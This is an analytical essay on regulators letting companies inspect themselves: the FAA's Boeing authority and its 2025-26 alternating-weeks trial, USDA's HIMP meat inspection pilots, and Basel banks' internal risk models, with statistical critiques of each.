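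The inspector general later traced some of the 787's problems to a check that Boeing and its suppliers should have done themselves. In a first article inspection, a manufacturer examines a part from its first production run to see whether its process can meet the design. It must repeat the inspection until the part passes. Of seven fuselage sections, only one had a completed inspection, and it was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier made 533 sections before it inspected one this way. Seven sections are too few to prove much, but whether the inspection was completed seems to have predicted whether a section had errors. The FAA was not monitoring these inspections, and its manager overseeing 787 production did not know that some were missing.

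### The 2022 renewal

Boeing still had its ODA for other tasks, and this came up for renewal in May 2022. Ian Won, who managed the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, renewed it for three years instead of the usual five. In a letter to Boeing, he listed the improvements the FAA would review:

- interference with the unit's members, and their independence
- timely correction of problems
- updates to the manual that governs the unit's work
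- the unit's audits of itself
- Boeing's safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards before they cause accidents

Won wrote that the FAA would expect "verification and confirmation of effective implementation" before the next renewal. These were conditions for renewal with a deadline, and they were more specific than the "desired results" that the NRC had asked of the nuclear industry in 1985. But Won named subjects without setting measurable standards. For example, he did not state how many complaints of interference would be too many, or how quickly Boeing had to resolve them.

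When the inspector general's office finished its audit in August 2024, nine months of the three years remained and progress was poor. Boeing had reported 34 allegations of undue pressure on its staff. The FAA had closed 14 of them after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. Boeing now notified the FAA of allegations within seven days, down from almost six months, but often left out details the FAA needed to judge them. The FAA had audited the safety management system only once, in June 2021, before Won wrote his letter. The system received no findings from Boeing's manufacturing quality system.

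The FAA caused much of this delay. A regulator that sets conditions has to be able to check whether they are met, and the FAA was taking about a year to decide whether a single complaint was justified.

### The attempt to restore authority in 2023

In August 2023, FAA officials who oversaw Boeing asked their superiors to let the company issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 and 787 again. The official who drafted the request said that quality had steadily improved. The inspector general's staff fitted a trend line to his data from more than 900 inspections of the 737 and found that the average number of issues per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month between December 2020 and July 2023, or by almost three over the 31 months. The trend was statistically significant (p < 0.01). For the 787, the FAA had performed only three inspections before the request.

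A rising count does not prove that Boeing's aircraft were getting worse. Inspectors may have become more thorough, just as the count of minor findings at nuclear plants depended partly on how hard the NRC looked. But then the data could not have shown an improvement either.

The inspector general asked what criteria the FAA was using to decide whether to return the authority to Boeing. The FAA said it had criteria but could not produce them. The managers who supported the request also did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure, which another FAA group was handling. This was a serious gap because FAA managers thought the pressure was likely to be greatest at the final inspection before delivery. When Boeing's unit had done these inspections before, Boeing could present an aircraft at any time and leave the inspectors too little time to check it, whereas the FAA's own inspectors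 had made Boeing book in advance.

The managers' one good argument supported letting Boeing's employees inspect some finished aircraft, with the FAA checking their work, rather than the full authority requested. Boeing said it had changed how it protected its unit from pressure, and the FAA could not find out whether the changes worked until those employees were inspecting finished aircraft again.

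On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Workers at its factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the panel to repair damaged rivets nearby and then closed it without the bolts that hold it in place.

The FAA limited 737 production to 38 aircraft a month and ordered Boeing to write an improvement plan. The agency's head, Mike Whitaker, acknowledged that its oversight had been "too hands off", according to Reuters' *FAA must address concerns before extending Boeing regulatory program, senator says*. Senator Cantwell pointed out that the fuselage with the damaged rivets arrived in Renton the same month FAA officials tried to return Boeing's authority.

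But the FAA itself had issued this aircraft's airworthiness certificate, as View from the Wing notes. The cabin wall covers the panel on a finished aircraft, so an inspector at the end of the production line is unlikely to notice missing bolts. Nothing suggests that Boeing's employees would have done better. The accident was a failure of Boeing's production and the FAA's oversight of it, so it is poor evidence about who should sign the final certificate.

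In October 2024, the inspector general recommended that the FAA set "specific and measurable criteria" for Boeing to meet before it regained any delegated authority. The FAA agreed to set them by 30 September 2025.

The ODA itself came up for renewal before then. In April 2025, Cantwell asked the FAA whether Boeing had met the conditions in Won's letter. The next month the FAA renewed the ODA for another three years, from 1 June 2025. When it mentioned the renewal in later announcements, it gave the length of the term but not its view of Boeing's progress on the conditions. The second short term suggests the FAA still had reservations, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

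### The alternating-weeks trial

The trial began on 29 September 2025, one day before the deadline for the criteria. Boeing's unit and FAA staff issued certificates for 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and to check that mechanics were following the approved design. It called this "limited delegation" and said it had reviewed Boeing's production quality first, but it announced no criteria for success and no end date.

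On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue all the certificates from 20 July. It said that over the previous eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when Boeing issued certificates and the weeks when the FAA did.

The trial's basic design was good because both sides inspected aircraft from the same factories in the same months, so a new supplier or a change in working practices would have affected both sets of results. The NRC had no such comparison in 1987, when accredited and non-accredited plants differed in many ways, or in 2026, when it cut inspections everywhere at once. The trial also addressed the managers' 2023 argument, because it let the FAA see how Boeing's unit performed without handing it every aircraft.

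If the aircraft were equally good in the weeks when Boeing inspected them and the weeks when the FAA did, similar findings would mean that Boeing's staff found about as many problems as the FAA's did. They would not show that the aircraft were well built, since two equally thorough inspectors would also report similar numbers of defects on bad aircraft. In its announcement, however, the FAA said the data demonstrated "consistent production quality", a separate claim that needs evidence about how the number of defects changed over time.

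#### Which aircraft went to which inspector

The FAA assigned aircraft by alternating weeks with Boeing, not at random. Alternation can work almost as well as random assignment if nobody can choose the week in which an aircraft comes up for inspection. But Boeing knew the schedule and decides when an aircraft is ready, so it could move an aircraft from the FAA's week to its own by delaying it a few days.

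Suppose that Boeing tended to present its cleaner aircraft to the FAA. An aircraft presented in an FAA week might have ten defects, of which the FAA's inspectors would catch 80%. One presented in a Boeing week might have 16, of which Boeing's inspectors would catch half. Both groups would find eight defects per aircraft, but Boeing's inspectors would miss eight and the FAA's would miss two. There is no evidence that Boeing did this, and aircraft could move from one week to another for innocent reasons. But the FAA has not described any rule that would have prevented Boeing from doing it. The FAA could have randomly assigned each aircraft to its own or Boeing's inspectors before Boeing declared the aircraft ready.

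Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own staff and that the company wanted its authority back. They had every reason to be thorough, but they may not remain so, just as nobody would expect the pollution auditors in Gujarat to stay accurate if their old terms came back. The trial shows how Boeing's unit behaved while the FAA was certifying aircraft every other week. That comparison stopped after 20 July 2026, and Boeing is trying to build more aircraft.

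#### How many defects the trial needed

The FAA has not said how many aircraft or defects it counted, but production figures allow a rough estimate of the number of aircraft. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA raised the limit on 737 production from 38 to 42 a month in 2025. At 42 a month, eight months would yield about 336 aircraft, or 168 for each side. Boeing builds far fewer 787s, so a separate comparison for that model would be much weaker.

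Suppose that the aircraft are equally good in both sets of weeks and that Boeing's inspectors find a fraction *r* of the defects that the FAA's would. The FAA's share of all the defects found is then

*q* = 1 / (1 + *r*)

If the two sides are equally thorough, *r* is 1 and *q* is one half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shortfall at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs a total number of defects of about

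*N* = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*q* − 0.5)²

If Boeing's inspectors find 80% as many defects as the FAA's, *q* is 0.556 and *N* is about 630.

| Defects Boeing finds for every 100 the FAA would find | Defects needed in total | Average needed per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2,800 | 8.4 |
| 80 | 630 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 68 | 0.2 |

If the average rose by almost three issues per inspection up to July 2023, as the inspector general's trend line suggests, inspectors must have been finding at least about three per aircraft by then. At that rate, they would find around 1,000 issues on 336 aircraft, enough for the trial to have detected a 20% shortfall but probably not one of 10%.

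Defects also tend to cluster, because one badly built aircraft may have many. If clustering doubled the variance, the trial would need twice as many defects, and it could easily miss even a 20% shortfall.

The trial was large enough to be useful for everyday defects but far too small for rare and serious ones. Suppose one finished aircraft in 100 has a serious defect that the FAA would catch and that Boeing's inspectors would catch only half the time. The trial would need to find about 68 such defects, 45 of them in FAA weeks. This would take about 4,500 aircraft in FAA weeks and another 4,500 in Boeing weeks, or 18 years of production at 42 a month.

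A clean record would not be conclusive either. If no serious defect were found on any of the 168 aircraft that Boeing's unit certified, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of seriously defective aircraft at 3/168, or 1.8%. At 42 aircraft a month, that would allow for up to about nine a year. Some defects could also have been missed, because a defect like the missing bolts can stay hidden until the panel is removed.

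#### What "comparable" means

A trial that finds no significant difference between two things has not shown that they are the same, because the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. The usual way to show equivalence is to set the largest acceptable gap in advance, then show that the data rule out a larger one. The FAA might have decided, for instance, that Boeing's inspectors should find at least 90% as many defects as its own, but it did not mention setting such a limit.

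When the FAA announced its decision, it gave no counts, no definition of a finding and no breakdown by seriousness. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Boeing's inspectors matched the FAA's on important defects or only reached a similar total by reporting trivial ones. The FAA also did not explain why it cited eight months of results from a trial that had lasted more than nine. There may be a simple reason, such as the time needed to analyse the figures, but choosing the period after seeing the results can change the answer. The NRC published its examination pass rates in 1987, so readers can still check Stello's claim that no difference was significant, but they have no such figures for checking the FAA's claim.

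The FAA could have answered several of these objections with back-checks, by picking some aircraft at random after Boeing's unit had passed them and inspecting them again before delivery. Any defects it found would be ones that Boeing's inspectors had missed, regardless of the week or how well the aircraft was built. The FAA would have learned more about Boeing's inspectors from even 30 or 40 back-checks than from another month of alternating weeks.

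If the FAA's summary is accurate, Boeing's unit did not find obviously fewer problems than the FAA did while both were inspecting. This is better evidence than the FAA had in 2023 and a reasonable basis for letting Boeing certify more aircraft, but a weaker basis for ending the comparison.

### Positions on the decision

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in the agency's announcement that inspectors could now focus on catching risks early in production, where he thought they would do the most good. He told Reuters that Boeing was "doing much better" and that the agency had wanted to be more collaborative without relaxing its requirements. Boeing said it would keep working under the FAA's oversight to build safe aircraft that meet every certification requirement.

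View from the Wing supports the decision. It correctly argues that the MAX's problems did not come from the airworthiness certificate. It also argues that the trial suggests the FAA adds no safety by doing the final inspections itself, but the trial can't establish that, since Boeing may have prepared its aircraft more carefully when it expected the FAA to inspect them.

The critics made their main arguments before the trial ended. Cantwell objected that the FAA had neither shown that Boeing met the 2022 conditions nor set criteria for returning its authority. The trial only partly resolves her objection, because the FAA has published neither an assessment of those conditions nor any criteria. In her office's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, Senator Tammy Duckworth accused the FAA of trying to recreate the permissive policies that had let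 Boeing sell flawed aircraft. Michael Stumo, whose daughter Samya Rose died in the Ethiopian crash, said in HeraldNet's *FAA's cozy relationship with Boeing at issue again after Alaska Air blowout* that the push for reform had ebbed as soon as the news coverage went away.

### What the FAA still inspects

The FAA still audits Boeing's factories, watches critical assembly work, tracks quality trends and assesses the safety management system. This may well be a better use of inspectors than having them issue the final certificate. Somebody watching the repair in Renton could have seen that the bolts were missing, but an inspector checking the finished aircraft probably could not have.

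However, the inspector general had found serious weaknesses in this kind of oversight. The FAA carried out more than 300 audits in three years, more than the 54 its policy required. But inspectors largely chose what to audit based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They rarely visited outside the first shift on weekdays, although Boeing does some tasks only at other times. Final assembly of the two models involves more than 6,800 processes, and the FAA kept no full record of which ones it had audited.

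Inspectors also tended to treat problems as isolated. They recorded 107 violations in inspection and testing at the 737 factory over three years and classed only three as systemic. One of the problems they classed as isolated was in work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. When inspectors class a problem as isolated, Boeing doesn't have to look for its root cause.

The FAA accepted all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations. It planned to finish a more structured approach to audits by March 2026, improve its tracking of violations and its oversight of suppliers by September 2027, and train inspectors on the new systems by March 2028. It therefore let Boeing issue the final certificates again, and began to depend more on production oversight, before it was due to finish repairing that oversight. In November 2026 the inspector general opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees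 manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

The same article reports that Boeing was struggling to raise 737 production from 42 to 47 a month and planned to cut about 2,500 jobs from its commercial aircraft business. The unit's members are now working under conditions that the trial did not cover, and without FAA inspectors certifying aircraft in alternate weeks, though neither the production increase nor the job cuts show that quality will fall.

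### What could end the authority

Boeing's ODA expires at the end of May 2028 unless the FAA renews it. The FAA can also take back individual tasks before then, as it did in 2019 and 2022. Its threat to withdraw authority is more credible than the NRC's promise to restore inspections if safety declines, because the FAA has shown that it will take tasks back from its largest manufacturer and keep them for years, more than six for the MAX and more than four for the 787.

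The FAA has not announced what would make it withdraw Boeing's authority again. Both earlier withdrawals came after the damage was obvious, first from two crashes and then from long interruptions to deliveries. A decline in Boeing's inspections would be harder to notice, particularly because an inspector who misses defects also reports fewer of them. The FAA could guard against this by continuing to certify aircraft itself during a few randomly chosen weeks each year, without notice to Boeing. This would give it recent results to compare with Boeing's before it decides on the next renewal in 2028.

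## Company inspection in US poultry and pork plants

Federal law requires government inspectors to examine every carcass, so the US Department of Agriculture cannot let meat company employees make decisions in its name, as the FAA can with Boeing's employees. In the late 1990s the department began a pilot that gave company employees much of the inspection work. It turned the pilot into permanent rules for poultry in 2014 and pork in 2019, although Congress's auditors had twice found serious faults in the evidence.

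### How the pilot changed the slaughter line

Around 2001, most American chicken plants ran about 91 birds a minute past three inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS). Each inspector checked the outside, the inside and the organs of up to 35 birds a minute, according to *Food Safety* (2001), a review by what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Pork plants had inspectors at three points on the line to check the head, the organs and the carcass.

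There were good reasons to change this system. Inspectors spent much of their time checking for feathers and bruises, which rarely make anyone ill, and they could not see or smell salmonella. Companies also had little reason to remove bad carcasses when the government did it for them.

FSIS called its pilot the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project (HIMP). HACCP stands for Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point, a method in which a company works out where contamination is likely and sets up controls there. In the pilot, company employees sorted carcasses and removed unacceptable ones. FSIS originally planned to have one inspector oversee the line and another check samples, with none at fixed points on the line.

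FSIS could not compel plants to take part, so it asked for volunteers among those that slaughtered young, healthy animals. Sixteen chicken plants, five turkey plants and five pork plants stayed in long enough for FSIS to measure their performance under traditional inspection. Managers said they wanted more control over their lines and higher output. In 1999 FSIS agreed with the inspectors' union to limit the pilot to 20 chicken, five turkey and five pork plants, and to end it for each species once a final rule was published. The agreement protected inspectors' jobs but meant the pilot could never produce much evidence about pork or turkey.

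### The performance standards

A contractor, the Research Triangle Institute, first measured how well government inspectors did. At each chicken plant, the institute's veterinarians examined about 2,000 randomly chosen carcasses that inspectors had already passed. FSIS ranked the 16 plants on each of five kinds of quality defect and made the 12th-best result the standard, so the four plants below it would have to improve. The standard allowed feathers, oil glands and similar defects on up to 80% of birds.

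FSIS allowed no visible faeces and no signs of serious infection. Traditional inspection had not met this standard either. At the 12th-best plant, 1.5% of the birds that government inspectors had passed had visible faeces on them.

These standards gave the pilot a measurable definition of acceptable results, which the NRC's training trial had lacked in 1985. The checks also had to cover enough birds. In the pilot, an FSIS inspector examined 80 birds per line per shift, up from 20 under traditional inspection, while a typical line processed more than 43,000. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 80 is compatible with faeces on almost 4% of birds, more than twice the 1.5% baseline. After 250 clean shifts in a row, that upper bound would fall to 0.015%. The inspectors' checks could therefore have been very informative, provided that FSIS combined the results across shifts.

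### The courts put inspectors back on the line

The inspectors' union, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), sued in 1998 to stop the pilot. A district court sided with the government in 1999, but the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (2000). The government had argued that inspectors could do their duty by watching others work. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Appeals court says USDA can't let company workers inspect meat* quotes the judges' reply that umpires do not become pitchers by watching people throw baseballs. The court held that the law required federal inspectors, not company employees, to decide whether meat was fit to eat.

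FSIS redesigned the pilot within months. It put one inspector at the end of each chicken line to look at every bird after the company had sorted them, and inspectors at up to three points on each pork line. In *American Fed'n of Gov't Employees v. Veneman* (2002), the D.C. Circuit accepted this version because inspectors would personally examine each carcass. The court also warned that it might judge a permanent rule differently, as AFGE noted in *Court Okays Pilot Food Inspection Model for Now* (2002).

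As in the nuclear training case, the judges were interpreting a statute, not deciding whether the programme worked. Their ruling still changed the pilot. Some plants left because its future was uncertain, and FSIS needed new data on the redesigned version. Even with inspectors back on the line, the 14 remaining chicken and pork plants had 22% fewer inspectors on the slaughter floor than before.

### What the auditors found in 2001

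By the 2001 review, the contractor had results from before and after the change at 11 chicken plants. GAO tested whether each plant's results had changed by more than chance would explain.

| Measure | Plants that improved | No clear change | Plants that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmonella | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Generic *E. coli* | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Signs of serious infection | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Visible faeces | 4 | 7 | 0 |
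| Animal diseases | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Bruises and sores | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Partly digested food | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Feathers and oil glands | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Digestive tract tissue | 4 | 1 | 6 |

The faeces results favour the pilot, since four plants improved and none got worse. The salmonella results are harder to interpret. Seven of the 11 plants changed by more than chance would explain, but some improved and others got worse, which suggests that something other than the inspection system was affecting them.

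The season is one possible cause of the improvement, because the contractor collected bacterial samples for only about six weeks at each plant and salmonella varies through the year. New equipment is another, because most plants had added brushes, water washes or antimicrobial rinses after the first measurements. FSIS replied that it was testing the whole system, including any changes that companies made. But plants under traditional inspection could buy the same rinses, so an improvement caused by a rinse did not justify moving inspectors.

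A control group would have helped to separate these causes. FSIS said it would have been unfair to turn volunteers away, but GAO pointed out that FSIS could have remeasured five chicken plants that had dropped out after the first measurements. The managers of two large plants had offered to run half their lines under each system. This would have been a better comparison because it would have tested both systems in the same building at the same time, much as the FAA's alternating weeks later did at Boeing. FSIS thought this would be too difficult to manage, and both plants left the pilot. Australia had tested a similar system by pairing each of three pilot plants with a similar plant nearby.

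The auditors also found that inspectors cited plants for faeces more often after the change, with one plant receiving 469 citations in ten months. FSIS explained that inspectors now had more time and checked four times as many birds. That could account for a fourfold rise, but citations at one plant rose more than twentyfold. FSIS still let every plant stay in the pilot. In Canada, a plant that fell below the standards of a similar programme would lose its licence to use the new system and have to requalify for an older one.

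FSIS required no training for the company employees who took over the sorting. Plants gave them between 4 and 80 hours of classroom training, while Australia required about 600.

Of the 210 inspectors and veterinarians who answered a survey, 71% thought products were at least as safe under the pilot, although 59% thought the lines ran too fast for safety. GAO supported the idea of the pilot but concluded that its design could not show whether the new system worked as well as the old one. It recommended that FSIS admit plants gradually, starting with those that had good records, and require sorters to be trained and certified.

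### The department's comparison of 2011

Ten years later, FSIS's *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP)* (2011) compared 20 pilot chicken plants with 64 traditionally inspected plants of similar output, line speed and location, mainly using data from 2006 to 2010. Inspectors at the pilot plants carried out 1.6 times as many checks away from the line. The pilot plants' rate of visible faeces was about half that of the other plants, and their rate of positive salmonella tests was about 80% as high. FSIS concluded that a system based on the pilot would be at least as safe as the existing one.

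The main problem was that the pilot plants were volunteers, and companies are more likely to volunteer if they expect to do well under closer measurement. Suppose salmonella is present on 10% of birds at ordinary plants but on 8% at the better-run plants that volunteer. The rate at the pilot plants would be 20% lower, the same gap that FSIS reported, even if the pilot had changed nothing. Matching plants by size and speed does not remove this bias, because similar plants can be managed very differently. FSIS needed to compare how much each group had changed since before the pilot.

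FSIS had before-and-after figures for some of the plants that volunteered, and these show a much smaller effect. An FSIS fact sheet reports that the salmonella rate at seven pilot plants fell from 6.1% under traditional inspection to 5.5% under the pilot. If each plant supplied 300 samples in each period, the difference is less than one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

The 2011 report also says that faecal contamination was about 19 times lower than the pilot's performance standard, which here means the 1.5% baseline rather than the zero that plants had to meet. FSIS later explained that it used the baseline for comparison and still enforced zero in every plant. The contractor's veterinarians had measured the baseline, but the department's own inspectors produced the later figure. In 2001 the two groups' results had differed for the same plants. The contractor found that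 three of 11 met the standard for feathers and oil glands, while FSIS inspectors found that all ten they measured did. Some of the nineteenfold improvement may therefore come from the change of examiner.

#### How much the last inspector caught

The report's figures also indicate how often the inspector whom the court had put back on the line caught contaminated birds. Verification inspectors, who examine samples, found visible faeces on slightly under 800 birds per million arriving at the final inspection point. The inspector at that point detected nine per million. On these figures, that inspector caught only about 1% of the contaminated birds.

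FSIS says the two rates are not directly comparable because the inspectors have different roles. An inspector who takes a bird aside can look at it closely, while the one on the line sees only its back. At the pilot's maximum speed of 175 birds a minute, the line inspector has about a third of a second to look. Some plants also remove faeces after this point. These are good explanations for the low rate, but they do not make the final inspection an effective safeguard. FSIS still concluded that one inspector per line was enough, partly because so few contaminated birds arrived. If that is right, the pilot's safety depended on the company's sorters and on the sample checks.

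### The 2013 review and the department's reply

FSIS had used its 2011 report to support a proposed poultry rule, but GAO's *Food Safety* (2013) found that the report was not the thorough evaluation FSIS had promised. The pilot had run for more than a decade, but FSIS had compared plants with the performance standards in only two periods, at the start and at the end. It did not use most of the back-checks from the years in between. Inspectors had recorded them on paper forms that were still at the plants, and FSIS said compiling them would take too much work.

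The salmonella comparison was also weaker than it looked. FSIS used routine tests that covered different plants each year, and it could not say how many. Pilot plants had significantly less salmonella from 2006 to 2008 but not in the next two years. The advantage may have continued undetected, because the number of samples in both groups fell by more than half between 2006 and 2010. With the number of samples taken in 2010, a drop from 7% to 5.6% would be only about one standard error, so it would usually not be statistically significant.

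FSIS had prepared no evaluation for turkeys because five plants were too few. It still included turkeys in the proposed rule, arguing that plants slaughter them and chickens in similar ways. For pork, only five of the country's 608 plants were in the pilot, and FSIS officials agreed that this would limit any conclusion. The department's inspector general had also found that three of the ten pork plants with the most violations from 2008 to 2011 were in the pilot. The worst of them had nearly 50% more violations than any other plant. More frequent checks may explain part of this, but the result is not reassuring given how few plants were in the pilot.

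The department accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, to disclose the limits of its data and to evaluate the pork pilot properly, but it did not accept that the poultry rule lacked support. Its written reply cited a 2002 outside review that had found its approach to comparing food safety data valid. That review assessed documents that FSIS had supplied, and it was too early to cover data from 2006 to 2010. Elisabeth Hagen, the department's under secretary for food safety, said the rule rested on more than the pilots, according to The Hagstrom Report's *USDA will not withdraw poultry rule despite GAO criticism*.

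Alfred Almanza, who ran FSIS, said the new system would prevent at least 5,000 illnesses a year, as Government Executive's *USDA* (2013) reported. That number came from a model. FSIS had published a range of 1,540 to 10,547 illnesses, which covered only 80% of the model's estimates, and GAO could not check it because FSIS had not explained several key assumptions.

### The poultry rule of 2014

FSIS's *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014) made a version of the pilot available to every chicken and turkey plant. Plants could instead stay under traditional inspection and keep their existing number of inspectors. FSIS again relied on the pilot, saying it had produced cleaner carcasses with equal or lower levels of salmonella.

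FSIS changed the system somewhat between the pilot and the permanent version. It dropped the pilot's numerical standards for quality defects and instead required plants to keep records showing that their birds were ready to cook. It also added requirements, including bacterial testing by every poultry plant. Most plants had to test birds both before and after chilling, but very small and very low-volume plants under traditional inspection had to test only after chilling. FSIS left the training of sorters to companies, although all 11 of the industry, labour, consumer and animal welfare groups that GAO consulted in 2013 had named the lack of required or standard training as a weakness.

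FSIS had proposed letting plants that adopted the new system run at up to 175 birds a minute. After objections about workers' safety, it kept the limit at 140 but let the former pilot plants continue at the higher speed. In 2018 it invited other chicken plants to apply for waivers to run at 175.

### Pork line speeds and workers' injuries

The pilot set standards for carcasses but none for injuries to the workers who cut and handled them. By 2013 the department had begun working with the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) to study one chicken plant outside the pilot that had permission to run faster. NIOSH reported in 2014 that 42% of the workers it examined there had evidence of carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful nerve condition of the wrist. It found no increase after the line sped up, but the plant had merged two lines into one, so each worker handled about as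 many birds as before. When FSIS cited the result as reassuring, the head of NIOSH objected that the study had not tested a heavier workload.

Worker safety also decided what happened to the pork rule. FSIS's *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP) for Market Hogs* (2014) had examined the safety and wholesomeness of the meat, using data from 2006 to 2010 and from 2012 to 2013. In 2019 FSIS let any market hog slaughter plant adopt a system based on the pilot, and lifted the line speed limit of 1,106 hogs an hour for plants that did. When FSIS proposed the rule, it said that injury rates had been lower at pilot plants than at others between 2002 and 2010, and it asked for comments on worker safety. In the final rule it said it had no authority to regulate worker safety.

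The United Food and Commercial Workers union sued, and in March 2021 a federal court in Minnesota ruled that FSIS could not set the issue aside after raising it. The court struck down the removal of the speed limit but left the rest of the inspection system in place. A regulator that leaves an outcome out of a pilot may therefore still have to address it in the permanent rule, possibly without good data.

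In November 2021 FSIS began a new trial in which pork plants could run faster if they adopted safety measures they had agreed on with their workers and supplied injury data. Six plants took part. FSIS also commissioned a University of California team to study workers at these plants and at chicken plants, some of which had speed waivers. The researchers reported in January 2025 that 46% of the pork workers and 81% of the poultry workers they assessed had jobs with a high risk of musculoskeletal injury. At the poultry plants they found no link between this risk and the speed of the main slaughter line, but the risk was higher where each worker handled more pieces per minute.

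This fits what NIOSH saw in 2014. A plant can run its line faster without adding to anyone's workload if it hires enough people, but a higher speed limit doesn't require it to hire them. The plants in the study had chosen to apply for waivers or join the trial, so they may have been better staffed than plants that would speed up under a general rule.

In March 2025 the department extended the waivers and announced that it would write rules to make higher speeds permanent. It said research had confirmed no direct link between processing speed and injuries. It also stopped requiring plants to submit worker safety data, which it called redundant. The finding about the main line supports the department's claim about injuries only if plants add workers as they speed up. Employers must still record injuries under separate workplace safety rules, but those records do not show how many pieces each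 worker handles a minute.

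## Banks' own risk models as a basis for capital requirements

A plant in the meat pilot could miss the performance standards and stay in the pilot. Bank supervisors set a stricter condition when they let banks measure their own trading risk, using a fixed table to raise a bank's capital requirement as its model's errors add up. They have no such table for loans, and both supervisors and outside researchers have found that banks often underestimated loan losses.

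### What capital requirements do

A bank funds its loans and investments partly with deposits and other debt, and partly with capital, which is mainly its shareholders' money. Shareholders bear losses first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before its depositors are at risk. Shareholders usually earn a higher return when the bank has less of it, so banks tend to want less capital than their supervisors do.

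In 1988 the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, set the first common minimum for bank capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets. A loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so a loan of €100 million required €8 million of capital. A mortgage had a weight of 50%, so a mortgage of the same size required half as much.

Every company had the same weight, however likely it was to fail. A bank could therefore lend to a riskier company, charge more interest and need no extra capital. Fixed weights also worked badly for trading, because the risk of one position depends on the bank's other positions, and two bets may cancel out. Large banks had already built models of these risks for their own use. Supervisors hoped that basing requirements on such models would make them follow risk more closely and give banks a reason to improve the models. The Committee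 allowed models for trading risk in 1996 and for loans in the 2004 agreement known as Basel II.

Under Basel II's internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and what share of this the bank would lose. The supervisor's formula turns these estimates into a capital requirement. Suppose a bank lends a company €100 million for two and a half years and would lose 45% of it in a default. If the bank estimates the probability of default at 1%, the formula requires about €7.4 million of capital. If the bank estimates 0.5%, the requirement is about €5.6 million, a quarter less.

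### How a bank gets approval for its loan models

The Basel Committee set out the conditions for using a bank's own risk models to calculate its capital requirements in *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004). The bank must meet minimum standards for its data, rating methods and internal controls, including at least five years of data on defaults. It must also use the ratings to run its business, for example when it decides whether to lend. A bank does not qualify if it builds one model to satisfy its supervisor and uses another to set interest rates.

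The bank must have used a broadly compliant rating system for at least three years before it applies, although national supervisors could relax this at the start. It then does a parallel run, calculating its requirement by both the old and new methods while the old one remains binding. Under Basel II, this run was to last a year for the simpler version of the approach. After the switch, temporary floors kept a bank's requirement at or above 95%, then 90%, then 80% of the old figure. Banks that used the advanced version started at 90%.

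After approval, the bank must compare actual defaults with its estimates for each rating grade at least once a year, and the supervisor can require changes or withdraw its permission.

American supervisors required at least four satisfactory quarters of parallel running, but the first eight large banks did not finish until 2014. Bank of America finished in 2015, after its supervisors asked it to change some of its models, which increased its risk-weighted assets. A parallel run lets the supervisor see what a model would do and insist on corrections before the bank's requirement falls. But it mainly shows how much the requirement would change, because a year or two of defaults is rarely enough to show whether the change is justified.

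### The trading-risk backtest

Trading models are easier to check because the bank gets a new result every day. The bank estimates its value at risk, the loss it should exceed on only 1% of trading days. The capital requirement is at least three times a longer-term version of this estimate. The bank backtests the model by counting exceptions, the days when it lost more than the one-day estimate.

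The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) tells supervisors how to respond to the count. Each quarter, they look at the last twelve months, or about 250 trading days. A sound model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average, but the number varies by chance. If each day has a probability *p* of an exception and the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is

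P(*k*) = [250! / (*k*! × (250 − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*)

A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and its multiplier stays at three. For a sound model, *p* is 0.01, and the probability of staying in the green zone is the sum of the probabilities for zero to four exceptions:

0.081 + 0.205 + 0.257 + 0.215 + 0.134 = 0.892

A sound model therefore leaves the green zone about 11% of the time. Now suppose that the model covers only 98% of days, so that *p* is 0.02 and the bank has twice as many bad days as it should. The same sum becomes

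0.006 + 0.033 + 0.083 + 0.140 + 0.177 = 0.439

This model stays in the green zone about 44% of the time. The full set of probabilities also includes figures for a worse model, which covers 97% of days.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Probability with 99% coverage | With 98% coverage | With 97% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% | 10.9% |
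| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

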